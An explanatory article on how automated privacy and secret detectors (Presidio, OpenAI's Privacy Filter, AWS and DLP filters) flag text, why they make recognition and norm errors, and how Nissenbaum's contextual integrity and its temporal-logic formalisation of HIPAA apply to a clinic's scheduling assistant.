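# How context decides what counts as sensitive output in automated privacy checks

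## What does an automated privacy check do, and what counts as a mistake?

An automated privacy check is software that flags, masks or blocks text that appears to contain personal data or a secret such as a password. Organisations run these checks on e-mail, source code, documents and databases, and on the inputs and outputs of AI systems. A component called a detector marks stretches of text and labels each with a type, such as name, phone number or password. A correct label does not establish that anyone ought to object to the disclosure, and many false alarms come from assuming that it does.

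### Personal data and secrets

Legal definitions of personal data are broad. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", including someone identifiable only indirectly, such as through location data. The European Commission has proposed narrowing this definition. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and negotiations were waiting for the European Parliament to settle its own position.

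American writers usually use the term personally identifiable information, or PII. McCallister, Grance and Scarfone's *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2010), a handbook for US federal agencies, defines it as any information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, plus anything linkable to that person, such as medical or employment records. Detectors work from a list of types, which is much cruder than either definition.

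Neither definition makes disclosure wrong in itself. The EU regulation uses an ordinary word, "recipient", for anyone to whom personal data are disclosed, and it counts a disclosure as a breach only when it is unauthorised and results from a security failure. McCallister and colleagues note that some PII, such as an organisation's public phone directory, needs no confidentiality. They also compare two lists of names, addresses and phone numbers, one for subscribers to a general-interest newsletter and the other for people who work undercover in law enforcement. A leak of the second list could do far more harm, but a detector would report the same types of PII for both.

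In this field, a secret is a credential: a password, an access token or an API key (a string that one program presents to another to show that it may use a service). Anyone who holds a secret can use it to gain access, which is why GitHub's *Concepts for secret security* warns that unauthorised users can exploit keys left in stored code. A secret need not concern any person, but detectors often list secrets together with personal data. The model card for Privacy Filter, a small detection model that anyone can download, lists eight types (OpenAI, 2026): personal names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets.

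### Where the checks sit

Some checks run before anything is stored. GitHub's *What is push protection?* describes one that scans code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if the code contains a credential. OpenAI recommends Privacy Filter for cleaning text before a company stores or indexes it, and also for cleaning e-mail, support transcripts and application logs.

Other checks examine both the prompt a user sends to an AI model and the model's response. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a filter that lets developers choose a different action for each. The filter doesn't examine text the model passes to another program, such as a customer's e-mail address sent to a program that writes a file.

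Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects an organisation's outgoing mail and uploads. Publishers of open data also need to screen datasets before posting them, and *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) studies that case. Developers use detectors to test a system before release. They send it sample requests, scan the answers, and record a failure if an answer contains a phone number. These tests have no real recipient, so unless a test specifies who is asking, the detector can judge only the text.

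### From a span of text to an action

Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, a common open-source detector, runs a set of recognisers over a text. Some are regular expressions, which match patterns such as three digits, three digits, four digits. Others are trained models that pick out things like names and places. For each match, a recogniser returns a type, a start, an end and a confidence score. In the documentation's example, "My phone number is 212-555-5555", the type is phone number and the span runs from character 19 to character 31, counting from zero. Nearby words can adjust the result, so "phone" just before the digits counts in favour of a phone number.

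The check then applies a threshold, which Microsoft defines as the minimum confidence at which Presidio returns a match. Microsoft suggests changing it when there are too many false alarms, but warns that every such setting trades false alarms against misses. NVIDIA's software for guarding AI models, which can call on Presidio, lets a developer set separate thresholds for the user's input, the model's output and any documents the system retrieves. Its sample configuration sets the input and output thresholds to 0.6, while the default is 0.2.

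A match that passes the threshold triggers an action. The check can mask the matched text with a placeholder such as {NAME}, block the whole message and show a standard notice instead, or leave the text unchanged and only report the match. In AWS's filter, the developer chooses one of these actions for each type of sensitive information.

OpenAI says that its model finds candidate spans and their classes, while the surrounding system decides whether to mask, remove or replace them, raise an alert, or ask for human review. This leaves room for judgement, but in practice the surrounding system often applies a fixed action to each type, such as masking every phone number. Telkamp and Hulsebos observe that Presidio and Google's DLP service count any match to a known PII pattern as sensitive. They point out that an address may be harmless on an organisation's public website but reveal where somebody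 lives in another document.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose a set of test messages contains 50 real phone numbers. A check flags 60 strings. Of these, 45 are phone numbers (true positives) and 15 are order numbers with a similar shape (false positives). It misses the other 5 phone numbers (false negatives). Two ratios summarise the result:

- precision = true positives / everything flagged = 45/60 = 75%
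- recall = true positives / everything that should have been flagged = 45/50 = 90%

Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single figure, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is about 82% here. A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall.

The phrase "should have been flagged" carries a lot of weight in those formulas. The count above assumes that every real phone number belongs in that group. Now let the messages come from a company whose staff directory answers queries. Of the 50 numbers, 32 are directory entries that went to people who had asked for them, and 18 went out by mistake. The check caught 30 of the directory entries and 15 of the mistakes. If the question is whether the disclosure should have happened, precision is 15/60, or 25%, and recall is 15/18, or 83%. Not one flag has changed. (Where wrongful disclosures are rarer than 18 in 50, precision falls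 further still.)

The check has raised false alarms over order numbers and directory entries. Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations*, has an example of each.

In one example, a company's DLP policy for tax identification numbers keeps matching the company's own product numbers, which resemble European tax numbers. This is a recognition error, because the flagged text is not the kind of data the policy is meant to detect. In the other, alerts under a financial information policy rise at the end of every month because the accounting department sends out billing information then. The policy correctly identifies customers' financial details in the e-mails, but sending them is part of the accounting department's job. This is a norm error, because the policy flagged an appropriate disclosure.

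Better recognition can keep a check from mistaking product numbers for tax numbers. Microsoft's solution is to define "product number" as a separate type and exclude it from the tax rule. However, someone who knows about the exclusion can get a real tax number through by adding a product number to the message. A recogniser that verified check digits might also work, as might a higher threshold if the product numbers score lower than real tax numbers.

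None of this would stop the alerts on the month-end bills. A score measures how likely a string is to belong to a type. A perfect recogniser would give every real phone number the top score, whether it appeared in a directory reply or a leak, so no threshold could separate the two. With an imperfect recogniser, raising the threshold first drops numbers in unusual formats, regardless of who received them. Improving the recogniser can make the problem worse, because it will then flag the 2 directory entries it used to miss. Microsoft advises the administrator to accept the month-end alerts. Raising the instance count, the number of matches needed to trigger the rule, would reduce these alerts but could weaken the policy during the rest of the month.

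A department may routinely send data that it shouldn't. In the same example, the company later adds a policy on personal data, and alerts spike on the same bills. The administrator opens the documents and finds more personal information than billing requires. This time Microsoft advises leaving the policy as it is and asking the accounting department whether it needs the extra data. The same e-mails produce a norm error under one policy and a justified alert under the other, and it took someone who knew what a bill has to contain to tell the two apart.

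Makers of detectors use "context" to mean the words near a match, which causes some confusion here. AWS gives the example of a string that could be an encryption key or a user ID, depending on the surrounding text. This kind of context mainly reduces recognition errors, but it can also reflect privacy norms to a small extent. OpenAI restricts several of its labels to private individuals, and has tuned an internal version that separates private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. Even so, the label describes the address but not who is about to receive it.

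A sample e-mail in OpenAI's launch announcement for Privacy Filter raises both kinds of question. Maya Chen writes to Jordan about a product launch and gives a phone number to call if anything changes. The filter masks the names, the e-mail address and the phone number. It also masks the launch date as a private date and a project file number as an account number. Those last two look like recognition errors by the company's own definitions, under which a private date is one that identifies a private person. Whether masking the phone number is a mistake depends on where the check is used. If the e-mail is being copied into a training dataset, masking the number is the purpose of the check. If the check were applied to outgoing mail, Jordan would see "[PRIVATE_PHONE]" instead of the number Maya meant to share.

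### One appointment, four recipients

Take a clinic in the United States whose scheduling assistant, an AI system, produces this line:

*Dana Whitfield, 555-0142, Thursday 9:40*

An assistant could output the same line about Whitfield's appointment in four situations. Whitfield, the patient, asks when the appointment is. Whitfield's doctor asks for Thursday's list. Whitfield's employer asks about the appointment. A programmer leaves the assistant's activity log, which contains the line, open to anyone on the web.

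HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, allows a provider to share a patient's information with the patient, or with a doctor for treatment, without the patient's authorisation. LIMSWiki's *HIPAA Compliance* includes both kinds of disclosure in a list it restates from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS says that a provider cannot give an employer a patient's information without authorisation unless other laws require it. HHS separately sets out a narrow exception for providers who carry out workplace medical surveillance or assess a work-related illness or injury, where the employer has a legal duty to keep or act on the results. That exception does not apply to Whitfield, and the open log serves no purpose on the list.

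| Recipient | Appropriate? | If the check blocks | If the check lets it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | Norm error | Correct |
| Treating doctor | Yes | Norm error | Correct |
| Employer, without authorisation | No | Correct | Missed leak |
| Public log | No | Correct | Missed leak |

A detector whose only input is the string has to give the same result in all four cases, because the string is identical. Blocking it withholds it from the patient and the doctor, while allowing it discloses it to the employer and the public. More training on names and phone numbers cannot help, because the input lacks the information that distinguishes the cases.

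Checking the whole message sometimes helps, because a log can usually be recognized from its text. But a reply to the employer could match the reply to the doctor word for word and differ only in the address. A check would need information from outside the text about who the recipient is and on what terms they may have the information. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, both help determine whether a flow is appropriate.

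Many other systems are meant to disclose personal or secret information. An account look-up tool shows a support agent the caller's address. A password manager returns a password to its owner, so a secret detector on its output would raise an alarm whenever the product worked as intended. Public registers publish the names of company directors. Leak-notification services have to tell people what has leaked. For example, when a developer overrides GitHub's block on a credential, GitHub can e-mail the repository's administrators a link to the secret. Privacy checks can also disclose sensitive values by design. AWS's filter can return the masked text along with a record of each match that includes the original value, so that the application can use the result.

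## Why can the same disclosure be right in one setting and wrong in another?

Dana Whitfield's doctor and employer can both receive the same line about Thursday's appointment, but only the doctor should have it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain such differences. The theory began with surveillance in public, where cameras and shopper cards record things that nobody was hiding. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that older theories of privacy handled these cases poorly, and that gathering or passing on information has to suit the setting it belongs to. Nissenbaum (2009) expanded the idea into a full framework in *Privacy in Context*. The book starts from the premise that people who complain about a privacy violation mostly accept sharing as part of social life but object when it is improper.

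### Secrecy, control and the public/private divide

Nobody would call it a privacy violation when Whitfield describes a symptom to the doctor, and a patient who kept the symptom secret would get worse care. Yet Whitfield loses some privacy under the definition given by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. Gavison, as quoted by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines privacy as a limitation of others' access to a person through information, attention or physical proximity. This comes close to equating privacy with secrecy, which shrinks whenever anyone learns anything. A rule that flags every phone number rests on the same assumption.

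Shmatikov also quotes Charles Fried, who defines privacy as the control we have over information about ourselves. This definition fits the consultation better, because Whitfield chose to speak. But a doctor may pass a record to another doctor for treatment without asking the patient, and may have to report certain diseases to health officials even if the patient objects. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, point out that HIPAA departs from the control view here. HIPAA even lets a provider refuse to show patients their own records if seeing them would endanger somebody.

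Control can also permit too much. Diamantis criticizes Nissenbaum in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* but agrees with her on this point, because US law largely let companies do as they liked with personal data if their terms of service disclosed it, and hardly anyone reads the terms.

Lawyers have also sorted information into public and private and protected only the private. Under the American doctrine Diamantis describes, nearly anything a person had made available to a third party counted as public. Nissenbaum replies in her book that "public" is not synonymous with "up for grabs". Other patients can see Whitfield in the waiting room, but that doesn't mean one of them may post a daily list of who came in.

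### The five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum replaces these ideas with a question about flows, meaning transfers of information from one party to another. Five parameters describe a flow:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass

The sender, recipient and subject matter because of the roles they are acting in, such as doctor, employer or patient. Confidentiality is a transmission principle under which the recipient may have the information but may not pass it on. Nissenbaum also lists need, entitlement, consent, notice to the subject, legal compulsion, sale, and reciprocity, where information flows both ways, as it does between friends.

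An informational norm specifies all five parameters. For example, a doctor may send a specialist a patient's test results when the patient's treatment requires it. "Medical records are confidential" is not a norm in this sense because it doesn't specify who must keep them from whom, or on what terms. In the usual example, given in Bit by Bit's textbook discussion *Privacy*, many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The cases differ in two parameters, the recipient and the transmission principle, and either difference might be enough to cause the objection.

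The norms come from contexts, Nissenbaum's term for structured social settings such as health care, education or voting, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. A norm makes sense largely in relation to those purposes. The purpose of medicine is to make people well, and patients who feared gossip would hold back symptoms that their doctors need to know about. That is a reason for medical confidentiality, but the same purpose can also justify exceptions. Nissenbaum accepts one exception, the duty to report specific diseases to public health officials, because she thinks it serves the values of health care itself, rather than as a general trade-off between patients' interests and everyone else's.

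Settings have different purposes, and so different norms for disclosure. People discuss their political choices freely with friends, but a polling station keeps each ballot secret so that nobody can coerce voters or retaliate against them.

### Norms written in temporal logic

A description in words leaves room for interpretation, and a computer needs something more exact. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) expressed parts of the theory in temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to earlier and later moments. As *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009) summarises the model, agents hold roles and send messages, each message contains attributes of particular people, and the recipient learns whatever it contains. A history of the system is a sequence of such steps, and the norms determine which histories are acceptable.

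Norms come in two kinds. A positive norm states that a transmission may occur *if* a condition holds. A negative norm states that it may occur *only if* a condition holds. A transmission is acceptable when at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm. In the notation of DeYoung and colleagues, who built on this work, with φ⁺ for positive and φ⁻ for negative norms:

```
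maysend(p1, p2, m) = (φ1⁺ ∨ φ2⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ1⁻ ∧ φ2⁻ ∧ …)

G ∀p1, p2, m ( send(p1, p2, m) → maysend(p1, p2, m) )
```

Here p1 is the sender, p2 is the recipient and m is the message; ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The G in the second line means "at every time", so the line requires that the norms allow every message anyone sends. Every negative norm must hold, so a single one can block a message no matter how many other norms permit it.

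DeYoung and colleagues used this structure to write out HIPAA's rules on transmitting information. They counted 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. Positive norms dominate because HIPAA generally forbids whatever no clause permits. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial privacy, by contrast contains no explicit positive norms, so a bank may send anything that no clause forbids.

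HIPAA's treatment rule is one of the 58. It allows a covered entity (an organisation the law regulates, such as a clinic) to disclose protected health information for the treatment activities of a health care provider. DeYoung and colleagues render it like this:

```
activerole(p1, covered-entity)
∧ activerole(p2, provider(q))
∧ (t ∈ phi)
∧ (u ∈ treatment(p2))
```

The new letters q, t and u stand for the subject, the type of information and the purpose. In words, the sender is acting as a covered entity, the recipient is acting as a health care provider for the subject, the information is a type of protected health information (phi), and the purpose is part of that provider's treatment.

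If the clinic's assistant sends Whitfield's line to Whitfield's doctor, all four conditions hold: the clinic is a covered entity, the doctor is treating Whitfield, an appointment at a clinic is health information, and the doctor is preparing for the visit. The norm therefore permits the message. If the recipient is the employer, the second and fourth conditions fail. Another positive norm might still permit the message, but if none does, the first bracket of maysend is false and the assistant may not send it.

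Psychotherapy notes show a negative norm at work. HIPAA requires the patient's authorisation for disclosing them, with a few exceptions. Simplified, the norm is:

```
(t ∈ psychotherapy-notes) → authorised(q) ∨ exception
```

An appointment time is not a psychotherapy note, so the "if" part is false and the norm holds automatically. Suppose, however, that the assistant attaches a therapist's notes to the message for Whitfield's doctor. They are health information too, and the treatment norm still permits the transmission. Without an authorisation or an exception, the negative norm now fails and the notes have to stay behind. (One of the exceptions lets the therapist who wrote the notes use them for treatment.)

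The temporal part of the logic is for conditions that depend on what has happened or must happen later. Whitfield might sign a form allowing the clinic to confirm appointments to the employer, and later withdraw it. A positive norm for that case could include the condition

```
¬revoked(q) S authorised(q)
```

where ¬ means "not" and S means "since". The condition holds if Whitfield authorised the disclosure at some time in the past and has not revoked it since then. Obligations can also point forwards. Under HIPAA a hospital can list a comatose patient in its directory without first offering a chance to opt out, but it must make the offer when that becomes practicable.

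Writing the laws out so exactly exposed some problems with them. GLBA restricts how a company that receives customer data from a bank can pass it on. As DeYoung and colleagues read the clause, it binds only a company that got the data directly from the bank, so a company that got it from that first recipient can pass it to anyone. They also found nothing in HIPAA that settles whether a stated purpose limits only the transmission or also what the recipient does with the information afterwards.

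### Changing one parameter at a time

Take the appropriate flow from the clinic to the doctor and change one parameter in each row:

| Parameter | Original value | New value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | Whitfield | Still appropriate |
| Recipient | Whitfield's doctor | Whitfield's employer, without authorisation | Inappropriate |
| Subject | Whitfield | A patient this doctor does not treat | Inappropriate |
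| Information type | Appointment details | Psychotherapy notes, without authorisation | Inappropriate |
| Transmission principle | Needed for treatment | Wanted for selling vitamins to patients | Inappropriate |

Every change in the table reverses the verdict except changing the sender. The sender still matters if we start from the employer's row, because Whitfield may tell the employer about the Thursday 9:40 appointment but the clinic may not. The parameters are also less independent than they look in a table. A doctor who doesn't treat a patient will rarely need that patient's appointment details for treatment, so changing the subject tends to change the transmission principle as well.

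A detector that reads only the string has no access to the sender, the recipient or the transmission principle, and it can only partly identify the subject and the type of information. It can mark "Dana Whitfield" as a name, but it can't determine that Whitfield is this doctor's patient. "Thursday 9:40" looks like a date and time, and it is health information only because it comes from a clinic. The line stays the same when the doctor starts selling vitamins, so the detector can't register that change.

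A detector can help check one of the treatment norm's four conditions, that the message contains health information. DeYoung and colleagues thought that classifying raw messages was too complex to define formally and left it to people, but detectors have since automated some of it. The other three conditions concern roles and purposes, which a clinic may record in a staff list or an appointment book.

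Knowing somebody's job is not always enough, though. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, who study how AI models respond to requests for private information, illustrate this with a buyer's home address on an online marketplace:

- Another shopper asks for it while the two are comparing laptops.
- The shopper who asks works for a courier firm, but is only there to discuss laptops.
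- The buyer has ordered something and a delivery address is needed, but the person asking works in the retailer's marketing team.
- The delivery team asks for it after checkout.

Only the delivery team should get the address. The courier is given addresses every day at work, but isn't acting as a courier in this conversation. The logic of DeYoung and colleagues distinguishes the roles a person holds from the role they are currently acting in. The marketing employee is a harder case for a check, because the retailer does need the address and the request comes from inside the company.

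### Law and official guidance

Privacy rules had this structure before anyone expressed them in logic. McCallister and colleagues' handbook for US agencies compares the newsletter subscribers with the undercover officers to explain "context of use", which it defines as the purpose for which an organisation collects, stores, uses, processes, discloses or disseminates PII. This is one of six factors that help an agency rate the harm a leak could do as low, moderate or high. The others are how easily the data identify people, how many people they cover, how sensitive the fields are, what legal duties apply, and who can access the data from where. The handbook covers a narrower question than Nissenbaum's. It is about how well to protect a collection of data, not whether a particular person should receive an item from it, but it does rule out rating data by type alone.

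Under HIPAA, context affects how much information may be disclosed as well as whether disclosure is allowed. The minimum-necessary rule requires a covered entity to make reasonable efforts to limit a disclosure to what the purpose requires. A company that handles the clinic's billing might need the date of Whitfield's visit and the service provided, but not the doctor's notes. The rule doesn't apply when the clinic discloses information to a provider for treatment, or to the patient. A fixed limit on how much health information a message may contain therefore wouldn't work for every recipient, because a limit loose enough for a treating doctor would give the billing company too much.

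The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* applies across all sectors, but it also contains rules for particular settings. Article 49 allows some transfers of personal data out of the EU without the usual safeguards, including transfers from public registers. Such a transfer must meet the legal conditions for consulting the register, and it may not include the whole register or entire categories of the personal data in it. If the register is open only to people with a legitimate interest, they must request the transfer or be its recipients. So under the regulation, a register entry isn't free for any use just because the public can look it up.

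Nissenbaum suggests that the American practice of writing separate privacy laws for each sector, which privacy advocates generally dislike, may be the more promising approach. At its best, it puts the norms of each context into law. But it leaves gaps where no sectoral law applies, so she would add a general right to contextual integrity from which to derive the rights for each sector.

### Does the theory favour existing norms?

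If privacy means following the norms of a context, any new practice that departs from them looks like a violation. Nissenbaum concedes that the theory, up to this point, is "inherently conservative". She therefore treats a departure as only a *prima facie* violation, which stands unless someone can show that the new practice is morally better.

Her test for this has nine steps. The first five describe the new flow, its context, the people involved, the transmission principles, and any departures from established norms. A departure leads to the *prima facie* verdict in step six. Step seven evaluates the practice for harm and for its effects on freedom, power and fairness, and step eight evaluates how it affects the values and purposes of the context. Step nine is a recommendation for or against the practice.

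Suppose the clinic wants to give Thursday's list to a taxi firm so that patients who can't drive can get to their appointments. The firm would be a new recipient that doesn't provide care, so the plan is a *prima facie* violation. The plan would help more patients see a doctor, which is the clinic's purpose, but drivers would learn who attends the clinic, and most patients on the list don't need a taxi. It therefore seems better to share only the name, address and pick-up time of each patient who has asked for a ride. If the firm wanted the list for advertising, the first five steps would give much the same result, but sharing it would not benefit anyone's health.

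The conservative tendency is harder to defend when the established norms are bad. A clinic may routinely give patients' appointment times to their spouses, which is dangerous for a patient planning to leave a violent spouse. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, whom Diamantis cites, argue that an analysis based on norms can overlook the needs of vulnerable people in this way.

Diamantis also worries that companies could change norms through repeated litigation. A company that loses in court can modify its practice and try again. If it wins, the practice may in time become normal, and the theory then offers little ground for objecting to it. Diamantis is predicting how judges would use the theory if it became law, without any record of such cases. The prediction is still plausible, because a presumption in favour of established practice would protect the company's practice once it became normal.

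Nissenbaum can answer that the evaluation steps apply to old norms as well as new practices, since the test compares the two. But that helps only if somebody does the evaluation, and according to a survey that Diamantis cites, none of the computer science papers adopting contextual integrity based their technical work on its evaluative part. An automated check built on the descriptive part alone would enforce a clinic's habit of informing spouses just as it would any other norm.

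### What if contexts overlap?

Barth and colleagues' model assigns every role to exactly one context, but a real organisation can deal with the same person in more than one. Suppose Whitfield works for the hospital that runs the clinic. The hospital is then both health care provider and employer, and a note about Whitfield's back injury could belong to either relationship. US military rules on health privacy separate the two. The Defense Health Agency's *Psychotherapy Notes* (2021) excludes from its definition of protected health information the health information in employment records that a covered organisation holds as an employer. Under this definition, the same fact about the same person falls into a different legal category depending on whether the organisation holds it as an employer or as a health care provider.

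That solution works because the law has drawn a line between the roles. Diamantis's example is a search engine, where nobody has. Nissenbaum compares searching the web to doing research in a library, and libraries keep their readers' records confidential. Google, Diamantis expects, would describe its users as customers, or as an audience for its advertisers. Advertisers and website owners take part in each search as well and might describe it differently again. James Rule, another critic quoted by Diamantis, doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion even from the same facts. Nissenbaum's method is to start from a context at a familiar level of generality, such as health care, and then consider others nested within it, such as a teaching hospital. This gives analysts a common place to start, but it can't make a company and its users agree on what they are doing together.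 (How far people agree about particular disclosures is a separate, empirical matter.)

Overlap causes less trouble for a system with a single job. The clinic's scheduling assistant operates in health care nearly all the time, so its developers can write norms for that setting. A general-purpose chatbot may help with a medical question and then a cover letter in the same conversation. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue that with such systems, developers are tempted to make one privacy tool serve every use. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into AI models, and over three-quarters proposed methods meant for all uses. All 11 publicly available tools they found were for general chatbot use.

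### What if no norms exist yet?

New technology can create flows of information that people have no settled expectations about. In these cases, Nissenbaum looks for an older practice with the same function. Online banking involves the same customer, bank and purpose as banking in a branch, so customers can reasonably expect the same rules to apply to their information. Search engines are harder, as Diamantis explains, because a library and a shop are both reasonable comparisons but have different norms.

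When comparison doesn't settle the matter, an analyst can go straight to the evaluation and ask which flow best serves the relevant values. Diamantis objects that the list of values, which includes autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, is open-ended and that Nissenbaum doesn't rank them. This is a serious problem for a judge who has to choose between two well-argued cases. It matters less in a clinic, where people broadly agree about the purpose and many of the rules are already law. Diamantis doesn't propose a replacement and accepts that every other theory of privacy may be worse.

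Technology can also make the parameters themselves harder to apply. A norm about home addresses applies to information that people recognise as an address. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum considers raw data such as GPS coordinates, which can fall outside such norms because they have no settled meaning until someone interprets them. Yet a phone's coordinates at three in the morning very probably show where its owner lives.

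Another difficulty is that the usual five parameters allow for only one subject. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle information about several people at once, adds a list of secondary subjects. Its examples include group photos, contact lists and shared calendars. The logical version works for some of these because it checks each person's attributes in a message separately, so one forbidden entry is enough to stop the whole of Thursday's list. It works less well when a single fact concerns two people. For example, Whitfield is entitled to see the result of a genetic test, but the result may also reveal that Whitfield's sister is at risk of the same disease. A norm that allows for only one subject can permit that disclosure without anyone considering the sister.

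## Why do personal-data detectors flag information that is meant to be shared?

A personal-data detector classifies text by type. It flags the phone numbers in a staff directory because they are phone numbers, and a better detector flags more of them. Detectors differ in how much of the surrounding text they use, and some newer ones distinguish private individuals' data from other data. The common designs don't take the recipient as an input.

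### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors look for shapes. A pattern for payment cards might match any sixteen digits, with or without spaces. Plenty of sixteen-digit strings aren't card numbers, so many detectors also run a checksum, a calculation that valid numbers satisfy by design. Card numbers use the Luhn checksum:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Where doubling gives a two-digit number, subtract 9.
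3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

In the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the checksum doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, which together contribute 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. About one random string of digits in ten would also pass. The checksum for international bank account numbers is stricter and lets through about one in 97.

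A checksum uses only the digits, so a number that isn't a card number can still pass. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026), who built a detector at Cisco, give the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111". The string has the shape of a card number and passes the checksum, and only the words before it show that it is an order number. Pattern detectors therefore also look for context words, such as "card" or "payment".

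Hsu and Berlin's work suggests how much labeling can depend on words that name the category. They used GPT-5 Mini to relabel a public dataset of synthetic messages, under a rule that the text itself must make the category clear. They then looked at five kinds of number, including card and passport numbers. Of the examples where both the old and new labels marked such a number, 54.2% contained a word naming the category, compared with 0.24% of those where only the old labels did. One example marked only by the old labels is "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original dataset counts as containing a passport number.

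Context words such as "phone" help a detector tell a phone number from an order number, but they don't help it tell whether the number was meant to be shared, because "phone" is as likely to appear before the number in a directory reply as in a leak.

### Named-entity recognition

People's names have no fixed format and no checksum, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, which uses a model trained on text in which people had marked the names of persons, places and organisations. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested Presidio in its default set-up, which combines a general English model from the spaCy software library with pattern recognisers for e-mail addresses, card numbers and similar data.

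The model can use the rest of the sentence to classify "Jordan" as a person in "Jordan called" and a country in "a flight to Jordan". "John Hancock Center" is harder because a person's name is part of the building's name. That example comes from *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a test for tools that mask text.

Researchers developed named-entity recognition largely on news reports, to identify the people and things an article was about. Its "person" category covers both a senator in a headline and a patient in a medical record. The model isn't trained to distinguish names that somebody has reason to keep private from names meant to be shared. The detector Presidio nonetheless treats every match as sensitive, as Telkamp and Hulsebos pointed out.

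### Token classifiers

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a token classifier, a newer type of detector that labels every token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI took a small language model that predicted the next word and retrained it to label text instead.

For each token, the model calculates 33 scores. One is for ordinary text, and the other 32 cover eight categories of sensitive text with four positions each: the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a single-token span. A decoding procedure then picks the sequence of labels with the best total score among those that follow certain rules, such as that a span must begin before it can end. In OpenAI's example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the output marks "Ben Morgan" as a private person and "12 3rd St." as a private address.

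In each layer of the model, a token can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. With the token itself, that makes a window of 257 tokens, about as much as a long paragraph. There are eight layers, each of which can pass on what the previous one gathered, so a clue up to 1,024 tokens away could in principle have an effect. (OpenAI also gives a figure of 128,000 tokens, but that is the length of text the model can process in one pass.)

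In practice, the model uses distant clues poorly. OpenAI generated test conversations in which a speaker says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later next to the code word. The model caught the number less often as the gap grew.

Nearby clues strongly affect whether a detector flags personal data. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on three sets of about 1,200 short English examples. One set contained only the personal data, one had a clue before it, such as "This is my home landline number", and one had the clue after it. Overall recall was 58% without a clue, 86% with a clue before and 71% with a clue after. For phone numbers, the figures were 32%, 92% and 57%. This is a problem when information is meant to be shared, because a helpful reply usually labels it. The label in "Direct line: 555-0142" makes the entry easier for a colleague to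 use, but it also makes Privacy Filter more likely to mask the number.

The window contains information about the recipient only if the text mentions one. If a developer added "Recipient: treating doctor" above each of the clinic's messages, the words would fall inside the window, but the model would probably still mask Dana Whitfield's name. It has no label for data that a treating doctor may receive, and its training labels don't depend on recipients.

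### What the "private" labels cover

Privacy Filter's eight categories have these definitions:

- **private_person:** the name of a private person, including a username that identifies someone
- **private_address:** a specific location associated with a private person
- **private_phone:** a phone number associated with a private person
- **private_email:** an e-mail address used for personal communication, or one that identifies a private person
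- **private_url:** a web or IP address meant for a private audience, or one that identifies a private person
- **private_date:** a date of birth, or another date that identifies a private person
- **account_number:** a credit card number, bank account number or other account identifier
- **secret:** a password, API key or other credential

The word "private" mostly restricts who the information can be about, which Nissenbaum calls the subject, and this prevents some norm errors. Hsu and Berlin report that Privacy Filter does not flag some organisational phone numbers that their own detector flags, so a company that checks a public web page with Privacy Filter is more likely to keep its switchboard number.

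A staff directory is harder, because its entries belong to individual people. The definition doesn't make clear whether an employee's desk phone is "associated with a private person", and in OpenAI's sample e-mail the filter masked the number that Maya Chen gave for questions about a product launch. The account category isn't limited to private people, so it covers the bank details on an invoice, which the customer needs in order to pay. Whitfield is clearly a private person, but Whitfield's doctor should still receive the appointment line.

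A developer can't correct these cases with an instruction, because Privacy Filter's label policy, which OpenAI calls static, can't be changed at run time. The adjustable settings only change how readily the decoder marks spans, which trades precision against recall. To change what the categories mean, a developer has to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples labelled under the new policy. OpenAI did this for the internal version that distinguishes private from public addresses.

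Another family of detectors, called GLiNER, accepts category names along with each text, so a developer can include "home phone number" and leave out "office phone number". Hsu and Berlin note that in popular versions this increases the processing needed for every text. Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that GLiNER models performed best with the category names used in their training, so choosing other names can reduce performance.

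Hsu and Berlin prefer to detect every identifier whose type is clear and let each application decide which ones matter. They argue that a narrowly defined detector will probably need retraining when an organisation changes its mind, while a broad one can stay as it is. This makes sense if the application does decide. If it masks whatever the detector flags, a broader detector will produce more norm errors.

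### One model, two label policies

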